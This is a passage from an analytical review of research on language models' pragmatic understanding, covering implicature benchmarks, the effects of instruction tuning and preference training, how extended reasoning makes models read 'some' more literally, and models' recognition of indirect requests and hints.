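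GPT-4 was almost 12 points behind people on the particularised items, but only about two points behind on generalised implicatures. An average over all 600 items largely hides that difference. Thirty worked examples did not close the gap, leaving GPT-4 at 72.0%, although written-out reasoning raised its score to 81.6%. The answer key is also weakest on the particularised items, as most people disagreed with it on 16 of the 94. But people were scored against the same key, so bad labels can't easily explain why GPT-4 did worse.

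Instruction tuning helped about as much with these harder, particularised implicatures as with the easier, generalised ones. With five examples in the prompt, Cohere's 52-billion-parameter base model scored 60.0% on particularised implicatures and 68.1% on generalised ones, while its instruction-tuned version, Cohere-command, scored 70.1% and 77.2%. GPT-4 was ten points ahead of Cohere-command on generalised implicatures but only one point ahead on particularised ones, so most of the lead that made it the best model in the study came from items that need little context.

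### Why one instruction per example might help

Ruis and colleagues attribute the advantage of example-level tuning to variety. If every example is in effect a new task, the model can't rely on a few fixed ways of turning an input into a label and has to infer what each instruction requires.

There may be a second reason, which the study did not test. An annotator who writes one instruction for ten thousand examples has reason to spell out the task, while a person typing a single request tends to leave out things that a good response must include. Someone who writes "my landlord hasn't fixed the boiler, what can I do?" wants to know how to get it fixed, not how to keep warm without it. Training on many such requests with good responses would teach a model to infer what people mean, even if nobody set out to teach implicature.

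Both explanations are correct only if the form of tuning caused the difference. The study provides some evidence that it did, but that evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests.

### How far the study isolates tuning

The example-level models came from two companies that had published little about their training, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no controlled comparison. They argue that example-level tuning is probably the cause because it was the most obvious thing the ten models in this group shared, and the models must have differed in many other ways.

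But the models in this group weren't all tuned the same way. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of research on English-language models, note that OpenAI instruction-tuned text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, while text-davinci-003 also had reinforcement learning from human preferences. This difference seems to matter little for the main result. The two models without reinforcement learning already scored above 70% zero-shot, and text-davinci-003 scored within a point of text-davinci-002 in the zero-shot and five-example tests.

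The conclusion about benchmark-level tuning is much weaker because it has no baseline. T0 and Flan-T5 both descend from Google's T5 models, which the study did not include, so we can't tell from it whether the tuning helped, hurt or made no difference. Neither family went above 11 billion parameters. Their scores were also erratic. Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters scored 63.3% zero-shot, higher than any base model in the study, while the 3-billion version scored 52.5%. The lower score might reflect trouble with the yes/no format rather than a real lack of pragmatic ability, which should not appear and disappear between sizes.

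The best evidence for tuning comes from comparing Cohere's base model with Cohere-command. According to Ruis and colleagues, Cohere made Cohere-command by tuning the base model, so the two share a developer, size and pretraining data. At 52 billion parameters, tuning added 1.7 points zero-shot, 9.9 points with one example in the prompt and 10.3 points with five. This is good evidence that Cohere's tuning helped, but it can't show that using one instruction per example was the reason. Testing that would require a second copy of the base model with benchmark-level tuning.

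There was also early evidence that pretraining alone could achieve more than it had in the study's base models. BIG-bench tested only base models on its version of the items, and the best, Google's PaLM, scored 64.4% zero-shot and 91.7% with two worked examples. Ruis and colleagues objected that BIG-bench had removed the difficult items, and they are right that 91.7% overstates how PaLM would do on all 600. Still, two examples are very little to learn from, so PaLM could probably already make most of these inferences and needed the examples only to learn the format.

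### Following one model through its training

A cleaner way to study tuning is to test the copies of a single model that its developers saved after each training stage. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with six models in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*. They thought yes/no answers were too crude a measure, so they also built AltPrag, a task in which the model has to explain a speaker's choice of words.

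In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday and one asks, "Are you going to the gym?" There are two possible replies:

- "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up."
- "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?"

Both replies mean yes. The model has to write a paragraph explaining what the speaker intends by one reply and when somebody might prefer it to the other. A good explanation of the second reply would mention that it is a joke and that it suits colleagues who know each other well.

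GPT-4o wrote 1,298 such dialogues along with reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked them and kept the 650 that all three approved, then doubled these to 1,300 by swapping the order of the replies. GPT-4.1 compared each explanation with the reference and scored it out of ten. In a separate test, it picked the better of two explanations from different stages of the same model.

The stages were pretraining, instruction tuning and a form of preference training called *direct preference optimization*, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses without first building a separate model to predict which one people would like. The table shows how often the copy from the later stage won.

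| Model | Instruction-tuned beats base | Preference-trained beats instruction-tuned | Preference-trained beats base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion (1 billion active) | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 61% | 90% | 89% |

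Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters already averaged about 6 out of 10, and preference-trained models generally scored 8 or more. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify why an explanation won. At every stage of training, the most common reason was that the explanation went beyond the literal meaning to the speaker's goal. After preference training, more of the wins came from attention to social matters such as roles and politeness.

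Yu and colleagues conclude that each stage of training helps, but in their table the largest OLMo-2 base model beat its instruction-tuned copy more often than it lost. The table also shows a pattern they don't discuss. In both OLMo-2 and Llama, instruction tuning helped less at the largest size than at the smallest, while preference training helped more. Perhaps a large base model already explains replies about as well as the human-written examples in instruction tuning, and so has little to learn from imitating them, but five models are too few to settle that.

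A larger doubt is whether AltPrag measures understanding or essay quality. Preference training makes a model write answers that readers like. In the one example that the paper follows through all three stages, the base model misreads one of the two replies. The preference-trained copy avoids this error, but it also writes more, contrasts the replies at length and adds situations in which a speaker might prefer the first one. The grader may be rewarding any of these differences. The reference answers came from GPT-4o, which is also preference-trained, so a model may match them partly by writing in a similar style. GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed reasonably well with those of two human raters, with Cohen's κ between 0.56 and 0.73 for the pairwise choices (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the human raters may also have favoured thorough answers.

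The Allen Institute for AI also tuned all six series, so the results don't show whether another developer's instruction tuning would add as much.

### The old items with newer models

Yu and colleagues also ran the original yes/no test, zero-shot, on newer base models.

| Base model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2022 study) | 175 billion | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 63.8% |
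| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 69.5% |
| OLMo-2 | 7 billion | 71.7% |
| OLMo-2 | 13 billion | 70.5% |
| OLMo-2 | 32 billion | 75.5% |

In 2022, models with only pretraining generally scored near chance on indirect replies, but that is no longer true. OLMo-2 with 32 billion parameters and no instruction tuning did better zero-shot than ChatGPT or any of the text-davinci models had. The smallest Qwen3 model beat a GPT-3 model almost three hundred times its size.

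It is less clear why newer base models do better. Yu and colleagues point to the amount and quality of pretraining text, and Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, trained on only 4 trillion, did better on this test than the 4-billion Qwen3, though worse than the 1.7-billion Qwen3 on AltPrag. These families differ in developer and data as well as quantity of text, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one from 2022. Contamination is another possibility, since newer pretraining text may include the test items, which have been public since 2020, or chatbot conversations that resemble instruction data. The researchers did not report how the tuned copies of OLMo-2 did on the yes/no items, which would have been the most direct check on the original claim.

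All of these are small open models by the standards of 2026. The 600 items leave little room to measure improvement in the strongest current systems. GPT-4 reached 82% without examples in 2023, and a model that always agreed with the majority of people would get 88%. A score well above that would more likely come from having seen the answers than from understanding people better than other people do.

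Researchers still use the collection, but often alongside harder tests. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) includes the yes/no task as one of several pragmatic tests. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* adds a follow-up in which the speaker cancels the implicature, so the first interpretation is no longer right. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) adds labels that the binary format lacks, including ones for a conditional yes, an answer between yes and no, and a reply that can't be classified without more context. In that study, a language model wrote German questions with indirect answers and assigned these labels, but only about 45% of the labels were right.

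### Size and tuning, apart and together

Comparing the Cohere models comes closest to an experiment that varies size and tuning separately. These are their scores when the prompt includes five worked examples, which remove most formatting problems.

| | 6 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.9% | 65.1% |
| Instruction-tuned | 68.6% | 75.4% |

Making the base model almost nine times larger added about 4 points. Tuning the small model added almost 8 points. Doing both added 14.5 points, which is 2.5 more than the sum of the separate gains. That difference is smaller than the spread between prompt templates for some of these models, so the table doesn't establish that size and tuning reinforce each other.

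In OpenAI's models, size appears to help more when the models are instruction-tuned. From the smallest model to the largest, the tuned text-001 series gained 15.8 points zero-shot, while GPT-3 gained only 5.7. With five examples in the prompt, the gains were much closer, at 16.9 and 13.0. Much of the apparent advantage of combining size with tuning was therefore limited to answering without examples.

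Size alone seems to help. Yu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave the better explanation in 66% of comparisons with a smaller Llama 3.1 model that had the same pretraining data. But parameter count is a poor predictor of performance across model generations, since the changes in pretraining between GPT-3 and OLMo-2 mattered more than a fivefold difference in size.

The evidence that tuning helps on its own is stronger, because it comes from comparing versions of the same model with and without tuning. Tuning improved yes/no accuracy in the Cohere models and explanations in nearly all of the models Yu and colleagues tested. Part of that gain comes from a better grasp of what the test requires, but the rest remains when worked examples make the format clear. None of this tuning specifically targeted implicature, but researchers now train models for it directly.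 *Understand the Implication* (2025), for example, tunes models on indirect answers paired with written reasoning.

The narrower claim, that instruction tuning works with one instruction per example but not with one per dataset, has no such support. Testing it would require a single base model, two equal-sized sets of instructions, and a score corrected for the model's preference for "yes" or "no".

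## Does thinking before answering help?

Unlike tuning, writing out reasoning before answering can change a model's answers without changing its weights. This has mostly helped models interpret indirect replies, by more than twenty points in one early test. It usually has the opposite effect with "some" and "or". Most models become less likely to conclude "not all" from "some" when they think for longer.

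### Worked reasoning in the prompt

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning, either by asking for it or by including examples of reasoning in the prompt. Kim, Taylor and Kang (2023), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, used examples to test whether Grice's derivation of an implicature would help OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with the yes/no items of Ruis and colleagues. They wrote out the derivation for two exchanges. In one, Esther asks whether Juan is going to Paul's party, and he replies that he has to work late. In the worked answer, they go through Grice's steps, add the unstated fact that work usually takes priority over a party at the same time, and conclude "no".

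| Prompt | 600 items of Ruis and colleagues | 492 items in BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 63% | 68% |
| Examples with answers only | 71% | 77% |
| Examples with reasoning | 87% | 91% |

With the worked reasoning, the model scored just above the human average of 86.2% on the larger set. Some of the 24-point gain may have little to do with reasoning. Kim and colleagues' precision and recall figures suggest that the model strongly favoured one of the two answers when it had no examples. Seeing one "yes" and one "no" could correct that. The prompts also differed in format, since the model had to complete a sentence in the plain-answer prompt and answer a question in the reasoning prompt.

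Newer models gain less from thinking before they answer. Kou and colleagues ran the same items on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, which scored 79.7% without thinking and 82.0% with it.

### A theory instead of examples

Someone has to write worked examples for each kind of task. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tried a more general prompt, which summarised a theory of pragmatics, either Grice's cooperative principle and maxims or relevance theory, and told the model to reason in line with it. They tested both versions on 520 multiple-choice questions, taken from the material of Hu, Floyd and colleagues, about polite lies, indirect speech, irony, flouted maxims and metaphor.

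| Model | Answer only | "Think step by step" | Grice | Relevance theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 87.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.6% | 69.4% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 78.1% | 77.5% | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 71.7% | 69.6% | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 61.0% | 61.2% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 62.1% | 59.2% | 65.6% | 60.4% |

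Asking only for step-by-step reasoning lowered the score in four of the six models, though by less than a point in two of them. In GPT-4o, this prompt raised accuracy on irony from 69% to 86% but slightly lowered accuracy on polite lies and indirect speech. The prompt with the Gricean summary beat both simpler prompts in every model, by 3.5 to 9.6 points.

Sato and colleagues tested whether any learned-sounding instruction would work as well as one based on pragmatic theory. Telling the models to think in line with graph theory, computational complexity theory or a theory of syntax mostly lowered their scores. The researchers also invented a "Distance-Primacy" theory of pragmatics, which holds that anything said within 50 centimetres of the listener is a command. Describing this theory in the prompt cut Phi-4's accuracy from 78.1% to 67.8%, so the models do use the content of what they are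 told. But when the prompt only named a theory, GPT-4o scored 90.0% with the invented theory and 90.2% with Grice's, so the word "pragmatic" may have been enough in the short prompts.

The problem with the longer prompts is that they could raise a model's score merely by pushing it away from literal answers. The prompts state that speakers often mean something other than what they literally say, and Sato and colleagues chose these five kinds of question because they involve such meanings. Checking for this effect would require questions about speakers who mean exactly what they say.

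### What research on people predicts

Both studies changed what the model read as well as how much it wrote, so we can't isolate the effect of thinking from their results. Experiments with people suggest more than one possible effect.

Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck studied sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals" in *Some utterances are underinformative* (2004). The sentence is literally true, but anyone who takes "some" to mean "some but not all" will call it false. Huang and Snedeker (2018) report in *Some inferences still take time* that the adults who called it false took longer than those who called it true. Adults also call such sentences false less often when they have to answer quickly or keep something else in memory. These results support the *effort account* from relevance theory, according to which drawing an implicature takes mental effort. If thinking tokens work like mental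 effort, more thinking should produce more pragmatic readings of every kind.

The linguist Stephen Levinson held that listeners automatically infer "not all" from "some", then drop the inference if the context or a check of the literal meaning counts against it. On this *default-and-cancel account*, a model that uses its thinking to check what the words strictly entail will cancel the implicature. Thinking should still help with a reply such as "I wore gloves", which has no default implicature to cancel.

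A third, *developmental* account is based on the finding that children accept sentences like the one about elephants far more often than adults do. If pragmatic readings develop with competence, thinking should strengthen a model's existing tendency, making weak models more literal and strong ones more pragmatic.

The evidence about people is disputed. Some experiments find no delay when the listener already has the alternative "all" in mind. Children who accept the odd sentences give them the middle rating when offered three, so they seem to notice the problem but tolerate it.

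### Changing only the amount of thinking

Kou and colleagues tested these predictions on 40 open reasoning models and several closed ones. In a typical item, someone says "Some boys play", and the model must answer yes or no when asked if it would infer that, in this person's opinion, there are boys who don't. A model that answers "yes" has read the sentence pragmatically, and one that answers "no" has read it literally. They compared each model's answers with thinking off and with thinking on, capped at 8,192 tokens, while keeping its weights fixed. For GPT-5 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, they instead compared the lowest and highest effort settings. Where an open model had no off switch, they gave it an empty thinking block, a format the model had not been trained on.

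They measured the share of pragmatic readings, R, and how much it changed:

R = (1/n) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

ΔR = R with thinking − R without thinking

Here n is the number of items, and each r is, for one item, the share of a model's answers that take the pragmatic reading, excluding answers that commit to neither reading. For indirect replies, where only the pragmatic reading is right, R is accuracy.

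The table gives the change in percentage points for eight models. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Pairs such as "good" and "excellent" | Indirect replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | +6.5* |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | +2.5* |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −16.7* | −22.2 | +15.5 | +10.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −0.3* | +3.2* |
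| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | −32.9 | +26.0 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | +6.2* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9* | +41.7 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6* | +20.8 | +2.5* |

Thinking before answering made 30 of the 40 open models read "some", "or" or both significantly more literally. The main sets had only 26 to 33 items per word, so the researchers repeated the test on many of the models with 300 items per word. In the larger test, 47 of 48 changes remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

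Thinking helped Qwen3-8B with meanings that depend more on context. Its accuracy rose by 17.5 points on a second collection of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. On questions about what a sentence presupposes, which is a different task from noticing that a user's question presupposes something false, its accuracy rose from 49.5% to 71.8%. But the improvement may not extend to ordinary talk, because in a rerun of items from recorded telephone conversations, it recognised 36.0% of the implicatures without thinking and 38.7% with it.

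### Where in the reasoning the answer changes

To find out when a model switches to a literal interpretation, Kou and colleagues saved its complete reasoning on an item and cut it off after the first 32 tokens, then 64, 128 and so on. At each cut, they closed the thinking block and made the model answer. Plotting the answers against the amount of reasoning kept shows which interpretation the model would have chosen if it had stopped at each point.

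With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic reading of "some" on 35.8% of items. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens of reasoning and fell to 1.1% by the end. The researchers call this pattern "entertain, then cancel". They saw the same rise when they limited the model's thinking in advance instead of cutting finished reasoning short. On a smaller set of items, a limit of 128 tokens raised the rate of pragmatic readings by 37.2 percentage points. With a limit of 512, the rate was 5.1 points above the starting level, and with 1,024 it was 21.8 points below.

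In 67.4% of the "some" traces, Qwen3-8B gave a pragmatic answer at one or more early cuts and a literal one at the end. This criterion was lenient, because one pragmatic answer among as many as eight cuts was enough to count. Qwen3-32B showed no early rise. Its rate of pragmatic answers had fallen by 17.2 points after 128 tokens and by 56.7 points at the end.

None of the three accounts fits this pattern neatly. The effort account can explain the first 128 tokens in Qwen3-8B but not the collapse afterwards. Default-and-cancel explains the collapse, and Kou and colleagues consider it the best fit overall. But a default should be strongest before any thinking, and here the "default" was a minority reading that became more common once the model began to think. The account also covers pairs such as "good" and "excellent", but thinking strengthened their implicatures in the larger Qwen3 models,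 although Qwen3-8B still drew only about a tenth of them. The developmental account fits worst, because no model family changed direction with size in the way it predicts.

The content of a model's thinking seems to matter as well as its length. When the researchers started Qwen3-8B's reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, its pragmatic readings of "some" rose from none to 12.8%, compared with 2.6% after an equally long sentence about careful reasoning. The same sentence about intentions raised the newer Qwen3.5-9B from 1.3% to 44.9%, slightly above its level without thinking. This agrees with Sato and colleagues' finding that models do better when they reason along Gricean lines than when they only reason step by step.

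Kou and colleagues also tried taking a model's answer after 128 tokens of reasoning when the question was about "some" or "or", and its final answer otherwise. On new items, this raised Qwen3-8B's rate of pragmatic readings from 1.2% to 20.5%. The improvement is modest, and a user would need to know in advance which questions need the early answer.

### Which stage of training makes "some" literal

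Thinking can cancel a pragmatic reading only if the model would have given that reading without thinking, and training can remove the reading beforehand. Kou and colleagues compared copies of the same models saved after successive training stages, all answering without thinking.

In OLMo-3-Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, the base model gave the pragmatic reading of "some" on 75.6% of items. That rate fell to 39.7% after instruction tuning on examples that included written reasoning, and to 32.1% by the end of training. In Tülu-3, from the same institute, the rate fell from 46.2% to 14.1% with preference training and stayed there after reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues found that preference training usually improved a model's explanations of what speakers meant, so this kind of training can apparently help with one part of pragmatics and hurt another.

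Training on written reasoning doesn't always make a model default to literal readings. When DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning produced by its R1 model, the rate of pragmatic readings of "some" rose from 41.0% in the base model to 85.9%. The literal default therefore depends on how a developer trains the model, but the training methods differ in too many ways for these comparisons to show which difference is responsible.

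### Exceptions and failed predictions

Claude Sonnet 4.6's result, which appears to be a clear exception in the table, depends on how the researchers asked the question. They also tested a three-way choice, in which the model says whether "Not all boys play" must be true, may be true or must be false, given that some boys play. In that format, thinking made Sonnet's readings of "some", "or" and similar words 9.7 points more literal. Thinking also made Sonnet answer "yes" more often when they removed the speaker's sentence, so much of the apparent pragmatic gain was a growing preference for "yes". Claude Opus 4.8 became slightly more pragmatic when they reversed the question, but not in the three-way choice. Both versions of DeepSeek-V4 became more pragmatic, by 8.9 and 16.9 points on "some", but the researchers tested them only with yes/no questions.

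The same check weakens one of the main results. When the question was reworded so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, thinking made Qwen3-8B 22.7 points more pragmatic, starting from almost zero. Part of its literal shift in the original format must therefore be a shift towards "no". The three-way choice avoids this bias and still shows a 34.0-point drop in pragmatic answers on "some", but a model may treat it as a question about logic, as with any inference pair. GPT-5's result is more secure because the model became more literal in both formats, even though more reasoning effort made it more likely to say "yes" when the prompt included no speaker's sentence.

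Kou and colleagues had registered their predictions before the main runs, and several failed:

- They expected the literal default to appear during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It appeared earlier in both OLMo-3 and Tülu-3.
- They expected long, unrelated text before the question to make models more literal, as a memory load does to people. It did so in Qwen3-8B and had the opposite effect in Qwen3-14B.
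- They expected words such as "technically" to precede the switch to a literal answer. In Qwen3-8B they did so in only 20.6% of the traces that switched.
- They expected the sentence about the speaker's intentions to restore at least half of the lost pragmatic readings. In Qwen3-8B it restored less than half.
- They expected a fall in a combined score for "some", "or" and words such as "may". In Qwen3-14B, that score hardly moved.

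They also wrote sentences like "Some elephants are mammals" to compare models directly with the people in earlier experiments. The comparison didn't work because Qwen3-8B already accepted such sentences 96.7% of the time without thinking, which left almost no room for an increase.

### Is the literal reading a mistake?

A model that allows that all the boys may play has made no logical error. *Characterizing the time course of an implicature* (2003), a study of brain responses to sentences like "Some elephants have trunks", treats such sentences as true at face value but false if "some" means "not all". In the experiments that Kou and colleagues cite, between 54% and 100% of adults reject them. The researchers accordingly describe R as a choice between two permissible readings, but they also write that models "override what the speaker meant", which implies that one reading is wrong.

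But sentences about elephants are a poor guide to conversation, because everyone knows that the stronger statement is true and nobody has a reason to say the weaker one. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, took 46 sentences with "some" from recorded telephone calls and asked people how likely it was that "not all" was true. The average rating, adjusted for how each person used the scale, was on the likely side for every sentence. When a user says that some of the tests failed, an assistant that allows for all of them having failed will usually misunderstand the user.

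A model that chooses "not all", as people do, hasn't necessarily understood the speaker. Two of the larger models that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested chose it for every item even when they couldn't see what the speaker had said. Thinking may make models less likely to give this answer by default. In the rerun by Kou and colleagues, Qwen3-8B accepted "not all" on every item without thinking and on only 65.2% with it. But when the speaker took the implicature back, for example by adding that they all do it now, the model registered the change in 94.2% of cases with thinking and 46.4% without.

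Whether a listener should take "some" to mean "not all" depends on what the speaker knows. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the speaker had checked every case, so that "some" implied "not all", and others in which the speaker had checked only part. Annotators agreed with the intended reading in all 24 scenarios they judged. Most models hardly distinguished the two kinds of scenario. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B gave the "not all" reading only 4.2 points more often when the speaker had checked everything. For the larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion parameters, the gap was 84.0 points at low effort, but extra thinking at high effort reduced it to 62.5.

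## Do models understand hints as well as standard polite requests?

*Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension* (Trott and Bergen, 2018) cites an experiment in which over 80% of the requests that participants produced were indirect in some way. The stronger models recognise a standard form such as "Can you open the window?" nearly every time, but they do worse on hints such as "The air feels stuffy". The size of the gap is uncertain because the most direct test has only about fifteen English items at each level of indirectness. Some tests also consist entirely of requests, so a model could do well on them by classifying every item as a request.

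### Ten steps to the salt

In *Indirect Speech Acts* (1975), John Searle set out how a diner could get from the literal question "Can you pass the salt?" to the request. His ten steps, slightly shortened, are:

1. He has asked whether I am able to pass the salt.
2. I assume that he is cooperating, so his question has some point.
3. Nothing about this dinner suggests that he is curious about my abilities.
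4. He probably knows already that I can pass it.
5. So he is probably doing more than asking a question.
6. A request makes sense only if the hearer is able to do what it asks.
7. So he has asked a question to which "yes" would mean that one condition for requesting the salt is met.
8. People at dinner use salt and pass it to each other.
9. So he has drawn attention to a condition for a request that he would probably like me to carry out.
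10. I can think of no other likely purpose, so he is probably asking me to pass the salt.

The first five steps are Grice's reasoning, and they establish only that the speaker means something more. Steps 6 to 10 identify what that is, a task to which Grice's maxims were poorly suited. Searle could identify it because requests have known conditions. The hearer must be able to do the thing, and the speaker must want it done. Mentioning either condition can therefore suggest the request, as "I would like the salt" does by mentioning what the speaker wants.

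### Why listeners may skip the steps

"Are you able to pass the salt?" has the same literal meaning as "Can you pass the salt?", so the ten steps apply to it equally well, but it sounds much less like a request. Searle accepted that some forms had become the standard ones for requests. The linguist Jerry Morgan developed this point in 1978, arguing that "Can you...?" keeps its literal meaning, but that the custom of using it for requests lets listeners skip the reasoning. He called the implicature "short-circuited" because listeners could work it out but don't need to.

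The literal meaning of an indirect request can still matter. Clark (1979) distinguishes literal meanings that the speaker intends seriously from those that are only a matter of form in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*. Someone who answers "Do you know the time?" with "Yes, I do, it's six" responds to both the question and the request, while someone who just says "It's six" responds only to the request.

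The psychologist Raymond Gibbs argued that, with enough context, listeners can often grasp an indirect meaning without fully processing the literal one. Some of the evidence comes from reading times, which Trott and Bergen review. People read hints more slowly than conventionally indirect requests. Context affects the conventional forms too, since people read a request faster when its wording mentions the greatest obstacle to granting it. If a customer isn't sure that a shop stocks batteries, for instance, "Do you have any batteries?" fits the obstacle better than "Would you mind selling me some batteries?"

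A hint gives the listener much less information than a standard polite request. "Could you turn on the heater?" has a form that marks it as a request, and it names the action the speaker wants, whereas "It's cold in here" lacks both clues.

### Four levels of directness

In the 1980s, the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project compared how speakers of different languages make requests and apologies. It divided requests into direct ones, conventionally indirect ones and hints. In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) used these categories to build a test called READI, and split hints into strong and mild ones.

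| Level | Kind of request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| – | Direct | "Open the window." |
| 1 | Conventionally indirect | "Can you open the window?" |
| 2 | Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." |
| 3 | Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." |

A strong hint mentions something connected with the requested action, so the listener needs only one inference to reach the request, while a mild hint mentions no such thing and requires at least two. A remark about stuffy air is a mild hint to open the window because the listener must infer that the speaker wants fresh air, and then that opening the window would provide it. The boundary depends on judgement, since many people would call stuffy air an obvious reason to open a window.

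### Requests with pictures

READI has 45 items in English and 57 in Korean, all from levels 1 to 3. Each item has a generated picture of a social situation, an utterance, and four interpretations for the model to choose from. In one Korean item, somebody says "I think that spot over there is empty." The correct interpretation is a suggestion to park there. The other options are a statement about the space, a reproach to a driver who missed it, and an instruction to run over and hold it.

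Kim and colleagues tested eight models that accept both images and text. The five open models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model | English: conventional | English: strong hint | English: mild hint | Korean: conventional | Korean: strong hint | Korean: mild hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 93% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 89% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 100% | 53% | 100% | 82% | 67% |
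| HyperCLOVA | 87% | 93% | 53% | 100% | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 93% | 93% | 40% | 100% | 48% | 44% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 93% | 87% | 47% | 100% | 43% | 44% |
| A.X-4.0-VL-Light | 93% | 93% | 40% | 100% | 52% | 39% |
| LLaVA | 53% | 73% | 27% | 33% | 31% | 11% |
| KoLLaVA | 33% | 40% | 13% | 20% | 34% | 33% |

In English, every model scored lowest on mild hints. Strong hints were no harder than standard requests, with models averaging 85% on strong hints and 80% on standard requests. The models did worse when the wording gave no clue to the requested action, and their most common error was to treat a hint as a plain description of the scene. In Korean, the average dropped to 58% even on strong hints.

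The pictures mattered less than the design intended. The test is supposed to contain utterances that nobody can interpret reliably without the picture. But when the researchers paired each item with another item's picture, Gemini 3 still scored 80% in English, down from 93%, and GPT-5.2 scored 73%, down from 82%. In one level 1 item, a student asks "Do you think I could borrow your notes from yesterday's class?" and the correct option begins "To borrow the notes", which a model can choose without the picture. The drop in scores shows that the right picture helps, but most of the score comes from the words and the answer options.

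READI also has no human scores. Native speakers checked the English items, but we don't know how often people who had not seen the answers would choose the interpretation marked correct for a mild hint. If they chose it only 70% of the time, GPT-5.2's 53% would look much less like a failure.

### What fifteen items can show

The English percentages correspond to fifteen items at each level, so GPT-5.2's 53% on mild hints means that it got 8 of 15 right. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit such a result reasonably well, if we treat the fifteen items as a random sample of mild hints. The Wilson formula, which works for small samples and for scores near 100%, is:

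interval = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 out of 15, this gives:

(0.533 + 0.128 ± 0.283) / 1.256 = 0.30 to 0.75

GPT-5.2 might therefore understand anywhere from under a third to three quarters of mild hints. Its perfect score on strong hints has an interval of 80% to 100%. The two ranges don't overlap, so fifteen items are enough to show that mild hints are harder for it.

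Fifteen items per level are too few to rank the two leading models. Gemini 3's score of 13 out of 15 has a confidence interval of 62% to 96%. Comparing the models on the same items makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but even in the clearest possible case, they would differ on only five items, all favouring the same model. If the models were equally good, five differing items would all favour the same model one time in sixteen. A tester would need roughly 200 items at each level to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 80% from one of 90%.

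Pooling the models doesn't solve this problem, because they all answered the same fifteen questions, and a few badly written ones could lower every score. Across all 45 English items, however, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between indirectness and accuracy (p = 0.002). In Korean it was −0.22 and not statistically significant. They infer that Korean cultural conventions are a bigger obstacle than indirectness. But the overall Korean scores imply that only about five items were conventionally indirect, so the test could easily have missed a real trend.

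*VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test that pairs 1,677 images from films and first-person video with remarks that conceal a request. That is enough items that a score near 50% is uncertain by only 2.4 points either way. The multimodal models tested did far worse than people, often because they relied on something visible in the scene that had little to do with the speaker's purpose. But GPT-4o wrote the remarks under instructions to use sarcasm, humour, memes or idioms, so some failures may reflect trouble with that kind of language rather than with indirect requests.

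### Does understanding hints depend on model size?

Kim and colleagues cite an Italian study, Orsini and Brunato's *Direct and Indirect Interpretations of Speech Acts* (2025), for the claim that interpreting hints depends heavily on a model's scale. The study is weak evidence for that claim because the three models it compares, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, come from different companies and differ in training as well as size.

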